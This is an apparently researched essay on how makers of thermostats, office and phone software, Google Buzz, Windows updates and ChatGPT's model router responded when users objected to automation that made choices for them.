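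On Friday, January 11, the commission agreed to let customers reverse the utility's changes to their thermostats. Under the staff's revised plan, quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the utility could still reset the thermostat, up to 88 degrees, if the customer did nothing. The receiver stayed compulsory. Four days later, two commissioners removed the thermostat requirement from the code. American Thinker's *Big Brother steps back from the thermostat* (2008) reproduces the official notice, which moved the device to a separate proceeding and stated that consumers must be able to opt out of or into such programs.

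Jackalyne Pfannenstiel, who chaired the commission, said in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Selling the Smart Grid* (2008) that it had not thought through how people would see a device that might affect their homes without their knowledge. She said the commission had offered an override and a switch for the radio, but people still objected to the receiver itself. By her account, it also could not reassure them about emergencies, because other agencies had the authority to declare one. She described the utilities' power as a matter of "a few degrees", which was true of the price events but not of the emergency clause the commission had published.

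Her account fits the distinction between objections to losing control and objections about consent. An override addressed the loss of control, but it didn't help people who did not want the receiver in their house. The requirement was also easy to drop because it would not have taken effect until 2009, housebuilding had slumped, and utilities were already putting advanced meters in every home. No customer had bought or refused one of these thermostats, so market pressure played no part. The device later returned to California's code under a more careful name, with specifications in the California Energy Commission's *Appendix JA5 Technical Specifications For Occupant Controlled Smart Thermostats*.

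### Texas, June 2021

In Texas, by contrast, enrollment was voluntary and customers had a working override, but people still complained. On June 16, 2021, during a hot week when the state's grid operator was asking residents to save power, the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy ran one of its twice-yearly tests from 2 to 5 p.m. EnergyHub, which managed the program, raised enrolled thermostats by up to four degrees.

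KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* describes a Galveston family whose house became uncomfortably hot. In the thermostat's activity log, Karen Rogers found a "saving event" that the utility had started. She left the program and doubted that it had saved anything, because the family used more power afterward to cool the house again. A Houston family, whose thermostat had come with a home security package, was also surprised to find it at 78 degrees.

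Tucker Carlson, a Fox News host, claimed that power companies had adjusted customers' thermostats without permission, which Mulder rated false. EnergyHub told Mulder that every participant sees an offer in an app, accepts the terms and then gets emails about the application. Customers entered a draw for $5,000 toward their energy bills each time the company adjusted their thermostat. Someone in each household had presumably agreed, but a person who taps through an offer attached to a prize draw may not remember it a year later.

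Neither company announced a rollback. Both defended the program in statements to KPRC 2, and CenterPoint said only that it had no further tests planned. San Antonio's separate program also continued. CPS Energy's *FY 2025 STEP Evaluation Report* (2025) covers it alongside Power Players, a "behavioral" program, the type in which the utility sends messages and customers decide what to switch off. CPS Energy runs this advisory mode in addition to the automatic thermostats.

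### Colorado, August 2022

In the summer of 2020, Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity supplier, called 15 events in its AC Rewards program. Each lasted four or six hours and raised thermostat settings by four degrees after two hours of extra cooling. The consultancy Guidehouse surveyed participants, and Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes the results. In surveys after three of the events, an average of about 20% of respondents said they had opted out. Among those who had noticed the event, 44% said so, which implies that more than half of respondents had not noticed. Nearly half of the people surveyed after a day with no event also reported a change in comfort, so some of the discomfort that people blame on utilities probably has other causes. Nine in ten expected to stay in the program, and only about 4% left each year.

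On August 30, 2022, for the first time in the program's six years, Xcel prevented customers from overriding its thermostat settings. A power plant outage in Pueblo had coincided with temperatures in the 90s, and about 22,000 customers could not change their thermostats for several hours. 9News' *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* gives total enrollment as about 22,200, so the lock covered nearly everyone in the program. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* quotes Tony Talarico, who was used to overriding such messages and found the setting fixed at 78 or 79. Others reported homes as hot as 88 degrees. Denver7 later found that a woman in Greeley had paid $99 for a repair visit because she thought her air conditioner had broken.

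Xcel replied that customers had joined voluntarily and had agreed to give up some control for $100 on enrollment and $25 a year. If a summer has 15 events, the annual payment comes to about $1.70 an event. Guidehouse had found that few participants recalled any advance notice, and had recommended that Xcel tell customers more plainly what to expect. Xcel accepted that advice in April 2022, four months before the lockout.

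Xcel kept its authority to control enrolled thermostats after the lockout. Denver7 reported in September that the company might use its control programs more. Xcel did not mention the lockout in its next report to efficiency stakeholders, Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022). It reported over 6,300 new AC Rewards participants in the first nine months of the year, more than 1,000 of them because the program had begun to accept Google's Nest thermostats. Enrollment had grown strongly in the two years before the lockout, from about 12,000 devices in August 2020. But the nine-month figure covers only one month after the lockout and does not count people who left, so it cannot show whether the lockout drove customers away.

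Later evidence suggests that AC Rewards did not collapse after the lockout. O'Connor lists it among the voluntary, paid programs running in June 2026. EnergyHub, which handles enrollment for Xcel, was still offering Coloradans $100 to join and $25 a year in August 2026. If the lockout had badly damaged recruitment, Xcel would have had reason to raise the payment, though it may have accepted slower growth instead. During another shortage, on August 7, 2025, Xcel asked all its customers to set their thermostats to 78 or higher (Xcel Energy, 2025). That request was voluntary, but Xcel may also have adjusted some thermostats remotely that day.

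### The thermostat that learns

The Nest thermostat, launched in October 2011 at $249, took over decisions from its owners without a utility's involvement. Auto-Schedule built a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people made, starting after about a week. Auto-Away changed the temperature when a motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports on interviews with 23 users in 19 households during 2012. Ten of the households also kept diaries for about three weeks.

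The main failure was that the software could not tell a habit from an exception. When one man turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, the Nest treated the change as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers, and he was thinking of removing it. Another participant called the device "arrogant" because it changed the temperature she had chosen for the night. Auto-Away raised one man's home to about 80 degrees while he was working there. He switched the feature off, regretted it a week later when the air conditioner ran all day in an empty house, and still left it off because he did not trust it. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away let the air conditioner cool an empty home.

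Most owners worked around the errors. One erased the schedule and limited himself to three changes a day, so that the device would learn only what he wanted. Others deleted entries by hand or typed in their own schedule. Yang and Newman name nine participants for whom the learning worked well enough and eight for whom it did not, but even the dissatisfied ones generally kept it on as long as it left their manual settings mostly alone. Only one household had abandoned the thermostat. People liked the phone app and the energy history most. The researchers attributed the savings they saw to owners paying attention rather than to the automation, though later randomized trials could test that claim better.

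These customers were mostly affluent men with technical jobs who had sought out a new gadget. They probably tolerated more than an average household would, and noticed more. Nest did not scale back its automation in response. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes software that gradually shifted the schedule over several weeks to cut heating and cooling by 5–10%, though users could change it at any time.

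### Consent, payment and the override

| Case | How the household came in | Reward | Override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California draft, 2007 | Building code | None | None in emergencies, then offered | Commission withdrew the requirement |
| Texas, 2021 | Terms accepted in an app | Entry in a $5,000 draw | Yes | Program continued |
| Colorado, 2022 | Voluntary enrollment | $100, then $25 a year | Suspended for several hours | Program continued |
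| Nest, 2012 | Bought the device | Hoped-for savings | Yes | Automation expanded |

California's commission lost its requirement even after offering an override, while Xcel kept its program after taking one away, so overrides don't explain these outcomes well. The clearer difference is that Xcel's customers had signed up, even if some had not understood the terms. Older programs fit this pattern too. In ACHR News' *Contractors Cool to Utility Control of Thermostats*, a Michigan contractor said that 300,000 DTE Energy customers had a discounted service that let the utility interrupt their air conditioning, and that many believed it had never done so since the late 1970s.

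These cases don't show whether consent or payment mattered more, because every utility program that survived had both. The Texas program suggests that consent did, since a ticket in a prize draw is worth very little. But California's commission was also an easier target than a private utility, because it answered to the public, had no thermostats in place and had no revenue to lose. People could not avoid its proposal by shopping elsewhere, so they fought it through officials, as they had with the seat-belt interlock.

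Unhappy customers such as Karen Rogers can leave a voluntary program, while those who mind least remain. Xcel's 4% attrition is therefore a poor guide to how the general public would react. Low attrition also describes only the minority who joined. In 2021, about 17% of San Antonio's customers and 7% of Austin's residential customers had enrolled. These shares do not measure refusal, because many of the others may have lacked a suitable thermostat or never seen the offer.

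## Office, phone and web software that acted for its users

Users of office, phone and web software have many more chances to notice an automatic decision and be annoyed by it than users of home thermostats do. A utility may adjust a thermostat fifteen times in a summer, but a phone keyboard can change a word several times a minute. Software makers can also respond more easily, since they can change a program without anyone replacing hardware. Even so, Microsoft took almost two decades to give way in one case, while Google did so within four days in another.

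### Autocorrect

Autocorrect began in programming. In 1970 Warren Teitelman, a researcher at the Massachusetts firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, added a feature he named DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", to the firm's version of the programming language Lisp. DWIM was in use before Teitelman moved to Xerox's Palo Alto research center, PARC, where work on the language continued under the name Interlisp. Because of that move, people often credit DWIM to Xerox.

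In *History of Interlisp*, Teitelman traces his idea that computers should correct typing mistakes to two irritations. When he started programming in 1960, the Fortran compiler would reject his program with a message identifying a misspelled word on line 70. He thought that if the compiler could identify the word, it could accept it and carry on. Then one night he was using a teletype whose sticking keys doubled letters. Any competent Lisp programmer watching over his shoulder would have known what he meant, and he decided that the computer should too.

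Lisp normally stopped with an error when a program contained an unknown name. With DWIM switched on, the system searched a list of names that fitted the context and calculated how much each differed from what the user had typed. Doubled letters, swapped letters and wrong capitals counted as small differences. If the best match was very close, DWIM made the correction without approval and printed a message. Otherwise it displayed the match and waited for an answer. If nobody replied, it eventually defaulted to yes or no, depending on how close the match was. Teitelman describes users who started a computation, went for coffee and came back to find it finished, with several corrections made.

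DWIM therefore worked at several levels of Sheridan's scale. A close match was level 7, where the system acts and then reports. A doubtful one was level 5, which requires approval, but it could become level 6 if the user had left the room. The Interlisp manual from Xerox PARC lists a cautious mode that asked before making corrections, a trusting mode that made most of them automatically, and an off setting. DWIM started in cautious mode, but it always used the trusting mode for commands that the user typed for immediate execution, probably because the user was there to see the result. In an example from another Xerox PARC manual, a user types PRETTYPRNT for PRETTYPRINT. The spelling corrector searched the functions that the user called often, so it adapted to each user.

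Teitelman concedes that some people "reviled" DWIM. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, includes a story about a version he added to the command interpreter at PARC. A colleague typed a command to delete his backup files, whose names all ended in a dollar sign. He had none, so the software interpreted the command as a request to delete everything and started doing so. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files. The story may be exaggerated, but it illustrates a real weakness. Unlike a wrong guess about a misspelled word, which wastes a few seconds, a wrong guess about a deletion may be permanent. Teitelman had addressed part of this problem in 1970 by building an undo command that could reverse an earlier operation without disturbing later ones.

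Microsoft Word 6, released in 1993, automatically replaced common misspellings such as "teh" during typing. Later versions also changed formatting, turning a line that began with "1." into the first item of a numbered list. The undo command restored what the user had typed. Word 2002 added a small button beside the altered text, with a menu for reversing that one change or stopping all changes of that type. Users could therefore turn off the kinds of change they disliked and keep the rest.

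Phone keyboards depend on correction more heavily, because a fingertip covers several keys at once. On the first iPhone, in 2007, a proposed correction appeared in a bubble next to the word. Tapping the bubble dismissed it, and pressing the space bar accepted it, even if the user hadn't noticed it, so this was level 6. Each rejection made the phone less likely to change that word again. In 2014 Apple added a row of suggested words above the keys, which is advisory mode, but left automatic correction on. In 2023 it introduced a better language model and began to underline corrected words briefly, so users could tap them to restore the original. At the launch, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, joked about people who wanted to type a "ducking" word. Users had been complaining for years by then, and the website Damn You Auto Correct had collected embarrassing messages since 2010.

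Makers adjusted autocorrect instead of abandoning it, largely because people can quickly fix the errors they notice. Let *p* be the share of corrections that are right, *s* the time a right one saves and *c* the time a wrong one wastes. Autocorrect saves time overall when *p* × *s* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. Suppose, for illustration, that a right correction saves three seconds. If a wrong one is obvious and takes three seconds to reverse, the feature saves time as long as more than half of its corrections are right. If a wrong one is sent unnoticed and causes a minute of trouble, more than 95% must be right. Underlining corrections or offering a quick undo lowers *c*, so the feature can be useful even if its guesses get no better.

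The objections were also mostly about errors, which better software can reduce. No regulator took an interest, and anyone who disliked autocorrect could switch it off. Phone makers had a commercial reason to improve it, since a bad keyboard makes the whole phone unpleasant to use. Apple revised its keyboard many times in the thirteen years between Damn You Auto Correct and the underlining, so that gap is a poor measure of how fast the company responded. Market pressure improved autocorrect and made it easier to reverse, but did not return the decision to change a word to the user.

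### Excel and the names of genes

Automatic conversion in Microsoft Excel caused more lasting damage because people often missed it. Biologists identify genes by short symbols, some of which look like dates. When someone typed SEPT2 into a cell, or opened a plain text file that contained it, Excel displayed 2-Sep and stored the date as a count of days from the start of 1900. Changing the cell back to text therefore produced a five-digit number instead of the gene's name. Excel similarly treated identifiers with an E among the digits as numbers in scientific notation.

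Researchers had described the problem in print by 2004, when they found such errors even in a carefully curated public database. They recommended typing an apostrophe before the name or telling Excel to treat the column as text during import, but both methods work only if people remember them every time. In 2016 a study in the journal *Genome Biology* found errors in about a fifth of the papers it checked, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Excel blamed for gene name errors in the scientific literature*. MobyGeek's *Scientists Rename Human Genes Because Excel Keeps Mistaking Them For Dates* gives the number of papers as 3,597, so roughly 700 were affected. The study covered only papers with gene lists in Excel files, so the share among all genetics papers would be lower. A 2021 follow-up found errors in about 30% of the papers it checked.

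Before Microsoft changed Excel, scientists renamed genes that the software was converting to dates. In 2020 the committee that approves human gene names issued a guideline to prevent such confusion, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1 while SEPT1 became SEPTIN1. The committee had renamed 27 genes in about a year. But the old names were still in use in June 2021, when a biologist asked on Microsoft's support forum how to stop Excel from converting MARCH6 and SEPT6 (Xiao, 2021, *disable automatic text-to-date conversion in Excel*).

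Microsoft released a first version of an off switch for Excel's automatic data conversions in 2022 and made an improved one widely available in 2023. Fifadra, in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, presents it as an answer to customers' frustration. Users can now separately disable four conversions: turning entries into dates, reading an E as scientific notation, removing leading zeros, and shortening long numbers to 15 digits. They can also have Excel warn them before it converts anything in a plain text file and let them open the file unconverted, though one approval covers the whole file. The switch does not work while a macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, is running. Gizmodo Australia's *Microsoft fixes Excel feature that forced scientists to rename human genes* (2023) points out that the fix came three years after the renaming.

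Excel still converts entries that look like dates unless the user turns the function off. This default is reasonable for most people, who type dates far more often than gene symbols and want to sort and subtract them. Office Watch's *Scientists still don't know how to use Excel* blames the users, because Excel already had a safe way to import such files. But when about a fifth of papers by highly trained people contain the same error, the safe method is evidently too easy to miss. Many of the scientists who lost data probably never knew that Excel had converted anything, so they had no reason to look for a setting.

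Nobody forced Microsoft to act. Geneticists are a small fraction of Excel's customers and, more importantly, they kept using it. Leaving Excel would have meant persuading colleagues and journals to leave too, whereas one committee could change a gene symbol for the whole field. About nineteen years passed between the first published account of the problem and a widely available off switch. The objection was to silent errors, and much of the harm fell on later readers who reused the data and had no say in which spreadsheet the original researchers chose.

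### Clippy and the self-rearranging menus

Microsoft reacted faster to complaints about Clippy, the animated paper clip introduced in Office 97 to offer help. It appeared unasked, famously when somebody began to write a letter. Clippy was almost entirely advisory, since users decided whether to accept its help. The only thing it did on its own was interrupt, and people hated it for that.

Some Microsoft staff had disliked Clippy from the start. Steven Sinofsky, a senior Office manager, later revealed that its internal code name was TFC, in which the C stood for "clown", according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft turns 35*. Microsoft kept Clippy in Office 2000, but on April 11, 2001 it announced that the next version, Office XP, would turn Clippy off by default, though users could turn it back on. Microsoft (2001) said the new software was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary,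 or useful". The company removed Clippy in Office 2007, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft's hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today*.

The official explanation left out the company's commercial reasons. Microsoft turned users' dislike of Clippy into an advertising campaign for Office XP, with a website about Clippy's dismissal that drew some 22 million page views. InternetNews' *Microsoft Promoting Office XP's Usability With Web Campaign* describes a marketing department that had spotted an opportunity. Microsoft needed to give people reasons to upgrade, because Office's main competitor at the time was arguably the older copy they already owned. Dyck (2001), in *Microsoft Gives Clippy the Ax*, found it ironic that the new release's headline feature was the removal of a headline feature of the current one.

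Microsoft's promotion of Office XP is about as close as these cases come to a maker selling the removal of automation. But Office XP had other new features, and no sales figures separate the effect of Clippy's demotion from theirs. The angriest complaints in WNYC Studios' *Mr. Clippy* (2001), including a demand to switch off "that moronic paper clip", came from Microsoft's own promotional site. Many people almost certainly disliked Clippy, but the company had a reason to make the dislike look universal. The change took about four years, and users objected to losing control of their attention. Since Clippy left every decision to the user, its failure suggests that an advisory design can annoy people as much as an automatic one if it interrupts too often.

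Office 2000 introduced a less famous automatic feature, adaptive menus, in response to complaints about bloat. Jensen Harris, who helped redesign the Office interface, writes in Microsoft's *Ye Olde Museum Of Office Past (Why the UI, Part 2)* that Word 97 was the first version in which people seemed to feel less in control of the program, and that the press began to call Office "bloated". Feature requests kept coming, so the designers could not simply cut functions, and they used adaptive menus to make the program look smaller. As Harris explains in Microsoft's *Combating the Perception of Bloat (Why the UI, Part 3)*, a menu opened with only its most popular commands, and the rest appeared after a few seconds or when the user clicked an arrow at the bottom.

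The drawback follows from Harris's account of how people find commands. People can read a simple list from top to bottom and remember roughly where each item is. He argued that the nested menus of the 1990s made this harder because people had to keep track of the branches they had already checked. A menu that changes its contents according to past use also makes this harder, because a command may be missing from the place where the user last saw it. People who found this irritating could switch the adaptation off in a settings window.

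Microsoft knew little about how people used the menus. In a separate post for Microsoft, Harris recalls that its design decisions rested mostly on guesswork before about 2003. A designer who wanted to know which commands were popular would first ask a colleague who had worked on the product for a long time. Without usage records, the company could not see who switched a feature off, so this kind of market pressure could hardly influence the design of Office 2000.

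Office 2007 removed the adaptive menus more than seven years after their launch, replacing most menus with the Ribbon, a wide strip of buttons that mostly stay in the same place. In Hardcore Software's *078. A Tour of "Ye Olde Museum Of Office Past"*, Sinofsky writes that Office had become bloated "gradually, and then suddenly", and that the team decided to rethink the whole interface. He does not describe a revolt against adaptive menus in particular. Their removal was therefore one of many consequences of a decision the designers made themselves, after years of complaints about complexity.

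### Google Buzz

Google changed Buzz four days after adding the social network to Gmail on February 9, 2010. Buzz made each user a follower of the people they emailed and chatted with most. Once a user created a public profile, Buzz displayed the list of those people unless the user opted out. Tessler (2011) notes in *Google reaches privacy settlement with FTC* that the list could include former spouses, doctors and recruiters.

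Google's first and mildest retreat was to make the controls easier to find. Jackson (2010), in *Millions of Buzz users, and improvements based on your feedback*, announced on the second day that the option to hide the lists would be more prominent and that users could block any follower, but automatic following stayed. Two days later he conceded that this was "clearly not enough", and Google replaced automatic following with suggestions of people to follow. He also announced that Buzz would stop automatically connecting users' public photo albums and shared reading lists, and that Gmail's settings would let users disable Buzz completely. In April, Google asked people who had joined before the change to review their settings (Jackson 2010, *Confirm your Buzz settings*).

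Judging by usage alone, Google had little reason to retreat. In those first two days, tens of millions of people looked at Buzz and created more than nine million posts and comments. But many were only curious, and Jackson later acknowledged that some were unhappy to find themselves already following people. The Register's *Google backpedals (again) on Buzz privacy* suggested that this was no accident, and that Google deliberately pushed as far as it could and then pulled back if necessary. The article offered no evidence of this, although launching to all Gmail users without a smaller trial did make the mistake much larger.

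More than a year later, in March 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced charges against Google and a proposed settlement. According to the FTC, Gmail users had seen two buttons on launch day, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox", but some who clicked the second were still enrolled in parts of the service. The FTC also said that the option to turn Buzz off did not fully remove users from it. It charged that Google had used information people provided for email to build a social network without first asking their permission, contrary to its own privacy policy. The settlement required independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years, and the FTC later gave it final approval by four votes to none. Google settled without admitting that it had broken the law.

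Users and the press therefore forced the design change, and the regulator punished Google for the launch afterward. Google may have anticipated legal trouble in February 2010, but the speed of the change suggests that its immediate worry was losing the trust of Gmail users, who could leave a far more valuable product. The objections were about consent and privacy, so better predictions of whom to follow would not have helped. Public anger does not always force such a change. Facebook kept its News Feed despite a similar protest in 2006. Google closed Buzz at the end of 2011.

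### Windows upgrades and restarts

When Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015, it offered the new system free for a year to people with Windows 7 or 8.1, and displayed a box telling them that their upgrade was ready. In May 2016 users noticed that clicking the red X in the corner, which closes a window almost everywhere in Windows, did not cancel the upgrade. Microsoft counted the click as agreement, and first defended this by saying that accepting was the default. *No means no* (The Register, 2016) reports that the company agreed to change the box at the end of June. The new box would include a clear option to decline, and closing it would postpone the upgrade and bring the box back in a few days.

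The upgrade served Microsoft's interests as well as users' security. DW's *Windows 10 upgrade row settled* (2016) reports that the company was aiming for one billion devices, up from about 350 million at the time, and that it earned money when Windows 10 users used its search engine, Bing. Terri Goldstein, a Californian who ran a travel business, said that Windows 10 had installed itself without her knowledge and that her computer then crashed and she lost her files. She won $10,000 in small claims court, and Microsoft decided not to appeal, citing the cost of further litigation. The concession came about a month after the complaints about the X, but also only a month before the free offer ended on July 29, when Microsoft had little left to lose by giving way. People objected mainly that they had never consented, and press coverage probably mattered more than customers leaving.

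Once installed, Windows 10 updated itself. Monthly updates fixed security flaws and larger feature updates changed the system, and both could restart the computer at a bad moment. In October 2018 a feature update deleted some users' data. According to TechSpective's *Microsoft Commits To Better Control, Quality, And Transparency For Windows 10* (2019), volunteer testers had reported the fault beforehand, but too few had done so for Microsoft's system to flag it as serious.

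Microsoft's *Improving the Windows 10 update experience with control, quality and transparency* (April 2019) announced the first substantial retreat from automatic updates. From the May update onward, Windows would notify users of a new feature update and largely leave them to start it. This moved feature updates into advisory mode, except on computers whose version was about to lose support. Monthly updates stayed automatic, but all users, including those with the cheaper Home edition, could pause them seven days at a time for up to 35 days. After that, they had to update before they could pause again.

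The decision came almost four years after Windows 10 was released and six months after the data loss. TechTarget's *MS Backs Off Forcing Updates* links it to two faulty updates in a row and to complaints from business customers. Market pressure is a plausible explanation because these customers buy many licenses, though few of them could easily leave Windows. They objected to the errors and to losing control over when updates were installed, and Microsoft responded with longer testing and the new controls.

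Microsoft kept the monthly security updates automatic because an unprotected computer can spread an attack to others. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware hit hospitals and companies around the world, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. As with drones near airports, part of the risk falls on outsiders, so Microsoft could defend automatic updates as protection for them. Google could hardly make that argument for Buzz.

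Seven years after the first retreat, Microsoft went further. In *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), a letter published in March, it promised more control over updates and fewer buttons for its AI assistant Copilot. In April a Microsoft manager wrote that she had read more than 7,621 comments, and that the two complaints that stood out were badly timed updates and too little control over them. According to Microsoft's *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026), testers could then renew a pause as often as they liked, and the ordinary "Restart" and "Shut down" commands would always be available, even with an update waiting. Previously the menu had replaced those commands with versions that installed the update first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will allow users to indefinitely pause updates in Windows 11*.

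The renewable pause reached ordinary users in July 2026, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11's latest update will let you pause updates indefinitely* (2026). At the end of that month, Microsoft promised in *Windows quality* (2026) that a broader release of the changes it had been testing would begin in the fall. According to Microsoft's *Pause updates in Windows*, a user can choose any end date up to 35 days ahead and move it again later. Updates resume when the pause expires, so a user can avoid them indefinitely only by extending the pause about once a month. Microsoft thus accommodated users who actively refuse updates while keeping automatic updates as the default.

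Microsoft also redesigned Windows updates to interrupt users less while keeping them automatic. Since July 28, 2026, Windows has been holding back driver, firmware and similar updates so that they install with the monthly security update and need a single restart. Microsoft's *One restart a month for Windows updates* (2026) describes exceptions for emergency repairs, and Windows will eventually install any update that has waited too long. The change should satisfy people who were mainly tired of restarting, but it doesn't help those who want to approve each update.

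### Why some changes took days and others years

| Feature | From complaint to change | What happens now if the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Google Buzz | Four days | Buzz follows nobody (until it closed in 2011) |
| Windows 10 upgrade box | About one month | Closing the box no longer starts the upgrade |
| Clippy | About four years | Clippy stays off (until its removal in 2007) |
| Windows feature updates | Almost four years from launch | The update waits, unless support is about to end |
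| Adaptive menus | More than seven years from launch | Microsoft removed the feature |
| Windows monthly updates | Almost four years to the first pause for all users, eleven to a renewable one | Updates install |
| Phone autocorrect | Gradual changes since 2007 | The keyboard corrects the word |
| Excel date conversion | About nineteen years | Excel converts the text |

Part of the difference is technical. Google could change a website for everyone within days, while Microsoft sold Office in boxed versions that came out every two or three years, so Clippy's four years covered only two releases. But this doesn't explain Excel, which had received regular online updates for years before Microsoft added the off switch, or Windows, where users were complaining about the updates themselves.

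How useful the feature was to its users seems to matter more. People who wanted to decide for themselves got their way most fully when the automation was of little use to others. Buzz's automatic following and the misleading red X mainly helped their makers reach company targets, and Clippy helped few people by 2001. The makers dropped these features or changed the default fairly quickly once the complaints became embarrassing. Date conversion, autocorrect and security updates are useful to most people most of the time, and their makers kept the defaults but added switches, pauses or ways to undo.

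## AI assistants and agents

Users usually recognize a wrong autocorrection as soon as they see it. Automatic choices in AI assistants are harder to judge, because users rarely find out what a different choice would have produced. Several makers of AI products have nevertheless withdrawn features within days of launch. Some of these features acted on their own, while others ran only when users started them but were still unwanted.

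### The ChatGPT router

Until August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers chose from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Some answered almost immediately. Others, known as reasoning models, first worked through a problem step by step, which took longer and cost OpenAI more but usually gave better answers to hard questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025).

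When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, a router took over the choice of model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* says the router considered the type of conversation, the question's complexity, whether the answer needed tools such as web search, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train it on when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often the answers were correct. Users who reached their limit got smaller versions of the models. Users could see that an answer was taking longer but not which model was writing it, so the router was close to level 8 on Sheridan's scale, where the system reports its action only if asked.

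Subscribers could still select the reasoning model by hand, but their older models had disappeared overnight. Goldman describes people mourning models they had treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and developers complaining of worse performance. Many users also resented the loss of control. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, subscribers' allowance of reasoning requests had at first fallen sharply, and some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to steer expensive questions to cheap models.

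OpenAI yielded to complaints five days after launching GPT-5. Its *ChatGPT release notes* for August 12 announced a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", the return of GPT-4o for all paying users, and a limit of 3,000 reasoning messages a week for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. Three days later the company made GPT-5's tone warmer because users had found it too reserved. Users could now turn off automatic routing, but it remained the default, and OpenAI predicted that most people would stay on Auto.

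The backlash is hard to interpret because OpenAI had changed so much at once. People who missed GPT-4o would have been angry about its removal even without a router. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that the main problem was that GPT-5 did not feel like a leap. Others objected to errors, and OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other, though he could not confirm this.

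OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The share was higher among paying customers, the only people who had access to it. Even so, the August protesters were probably a small minority of ChatGPT's users.

### Why free users lost the router

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching between its fast and reasoning models for users of the free version and of Go, its cheapest subscription. These users would now get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. In its release notes, OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice", but that explanation is weak because these users could already select the reasoning model and were losing the option of having the software decide.

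Usage figures suggest why OpenAI rolled back the GPT-5 router. Shortly after the August launch, Altman said that the share of people using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report in which an unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that the router might return for them when the technology improved.

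No published figure shows how large the fall was. A fall is plausible, since people who get bored waiting for an answer can close the page, and few would write a complaint. Only the maker would see this kind of market pressure. These users may have wanted speed more than control, and OpenAI seems to have assumed so when it added a button that cut the reasoning short and produced an answer immediately.

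Cost is the other likely motive, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats it as the main one. Altman's figures count users rather than answers, but a rough calculation is possible. If 7% of answers came from a reasoning model instead of 1%, and each cost ten times as much as an ordinary answer, the average cost of an answer would rise by about half. Free users pay nothing to cover that, although OpenAI began testing advertisements on the free and Go versions in February 2026.

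Keeping the router for Plus and Pro subscribers fits both explanations, because subscribers bring in money and may be more willing to wait for a good answer. OpenAI could have adjusted the router to send fewer questions to the slow model, which would have reduced the cost and the waiting. Since it removed the router for free users instead, it probably saw little benefit to them in the measures it followed. But daily use is a poor measure of whether answers are right, because users notice a two-minute wait every time and may never notice a mistake, much as scientists overlooked the gene names that Excel had changed.

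The change let users choose the model again, but the default still mattered more than the option to change it. Before the router, under 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day. If they behave the same way without it, almost all of them now get the fast model for every question, including the hard ones.

### How paying users lost it too

OpenAI reduced the router's role for paying subscribers in several steps.

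| Date | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | The router chooses | The router chooses, or the user picks the reasoning model |
| August 12, 2025 | The router is the default | The router is the default, with "Fast" and "Thinking" as alternatives |
| December 11, 2025 | Fast model unless the user selects "Thinking" | No change |
| March 17, 2026 | No change | Automatic switching moves to a "Configure" menu |
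| August 2026 | A "Think" button for harder questions | A slider sets how much the model thinks |
| September 14, 2026 | No change | Automatic switching ends, except for safety |

OpenAI gave no reason for the September decision in its release notes. One reason may have been a change described in its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which gave subscribers a single model for both quick answers and longer reasoning. Users could then get a better answer by moving a slider, without knowing the names of models. This largely removed the confusing menu that had been the original reason for the router.

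By October, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer moved Plus or Pro users to a higher thinking level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The router had responded to such requests in 2025. In late November, OpenAI still offered ChatGPT Business customers a setting that let the fast option use extra thinking automatically.

Larger organizations had kept the router too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* described a setting, available in mid-2026, that let administrators have the router send reasoning requests to a smaller model without using the organization's paid credits. Employees could still select the full model manually if their organization allowed it. The automatic choice benefits the organization paying the bill rather than the employee asking the question, which may be part of why the router lasted longer in workplaces than among individual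 subscribers.

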